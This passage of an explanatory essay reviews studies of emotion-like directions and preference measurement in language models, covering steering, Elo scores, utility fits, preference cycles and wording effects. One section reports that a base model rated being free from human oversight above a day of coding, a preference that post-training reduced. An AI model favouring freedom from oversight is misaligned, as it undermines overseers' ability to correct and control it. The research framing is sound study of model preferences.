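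The readings also depend on context. In one pair of messages, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The messages differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, in the other. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. In another pair, a user says their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Just before the model's reply, the "happy" reading was much higher when the marriage was going well.

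Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activity like the sadness that stays with a person who reads a cheerful sentence after bad news. Emotion readings from the model mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user or to a character in a story. The team also trained a classifier to detect what a speaker was feeling when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues.

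Some reinforcement learners represent mood as a running average of surprises, which persists from one choice to the next. Claude may not need to store anything like that, because it can recompute the relevant emotion from the earlier conversation for each new word. Its replies could then seem to come from a steady mood even though no part of its activity stays the same.

### Human text or reward?

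Much of this structure existed before post-training. The team repeated the preference experiment on the base model, the network after pretraining alone. Its preferences were weaker, but the emotion directions predicted them in much the same way, and steering had similar effects. The two models differed most on unsafe or misaligned activities. In the base model, being free from human oversight scored 1619, above a day of writing and debugging Python code at 1429. After post-training, being free from oversight scored 620 and the day of coding scored 1589.

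Post-training hardly changed the emotion readings for being free from oversight. The "blissful" reading fell from 0.006 to about zero, and the "hostile" reading went from 0.012 to 0.011. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model disfavor this activity without much change in either reading. This shift in preference may involve other emotions, or the model's choice may not depend on these emotion directions. The shift also can't be attributed to reward alone, because post-training is not limited to reinforcement learning.

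Evidence from an open model also points to human text as the source. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and used them to find the 171 directions in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The main dimension of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. A second dimension matched arousal, but only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Hollowell did not repeat the preference or steering experiments on Gemma. Since Claude wrote the stories, the match may also partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion.

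Reward training can still use such a dimension. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained language models by reward and punishment in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The directions associated with rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite, and the punishment direction lined up with negative emotions. Steering with the punishment direction made models report feeling worse, refuse more requests and express more uncertainty, even if they had never been trained in the maze. The researchers therefore conclude that reward training recruited an existing representation of how well things are going. Training on examples, without reward, had largely the same result. This account differs from theories that equate emotions with prediction errors or other learning signals, because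 the evaluation exists before the learning signal and does not depend on it.

None of these studies shows that a model feels anything. A network that predicts what a frightened person will write next needs some representation of fear, whether or not it can feel fear. For this reason, Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and leave open whether the model experiences anything.

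### Do the choices fit one scale?

An Elo calculation gives every activity a score even if the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the scores alone can't show that the model has one scale of value. They also have no natural zero, because they are based only on comparisons. The score of 583 for defrauding elderly people shows that the model nearly always chose something else, but it doesn't show that the model evaluates fraud as bad. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones for a model, and finds that models try to end the bad ones when they can.

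Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether one scale is enough to represent a language model's preferences. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. The fitted model predicted held-out choices better for larger language models. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. When the same models answered open questions, they named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time, so the scale predicted open answers less well than forced choices.

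Later models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. But preferences that look this orderly can fail to work as incentives, as the paper's title indicates.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the remaining inconsistencies are not just noise. They repeatedly asked seven models about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose A usually beats B and B usually beats C. If a model judged all the options on one scale with equal noise, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every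 case, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

This result does not by itself refute the model used by Mazeika and colleagues, which allows unequal noise. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 0.1 for the others. The second then beats the third almost every time, while the first beats the third only 63 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule even though all three utilities lie on one scale. A cycle is stronger evidence against the model, because unequal noise of this kind cannot produce one. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

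Their alternative is that a model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them at random each time. For the moral dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of one ordering for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A model with several orderings would resemble the person who prefers concerts when rested and walks when tired, and a single score would average its orderings together. But the best fit for OLMo 3 7B also used almost five orderings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Several orderings may therefore reflect different mistakes or cues rather than different values.

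These findings are compatible with the high accuracy of a single scale. When most outcomes are far apart on the scale, it can predict nearly every choice and still make systematic errors on choices between close outcomes.

### The effect of wording and order

Some of what looks like preference comes from how the question is posed. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can change which option a model picks, even when the instructions seem to mean the same thing. They can also strengthen or weaken the model's tendency to favour options by their position or alphabetical order. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that models were very patient when choosing between earlier and later rewards, but their choices were unstable.

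Researchers usually deal with the effect of position by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. But a model that always answers "A" will then choose each option half the time, which looks the same as indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) acknowledges that it could not tell whether position bias or indifference explained one model's nearly even choices about matters of taste, such as names for a café. The same study put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages. Switching language changed the probability of a given choice by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six of each model's 18 preferences.

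In the Anthropic study, the individual Elo scores are less certain than the effects of steering. The scores come from one wording of the question, and another wording might have put the activities in a somewhat different order. The steering experiment used the same wording with and without the added direction, so wording alone can't explain why the scores moved, although it could still affect the size of the shift.
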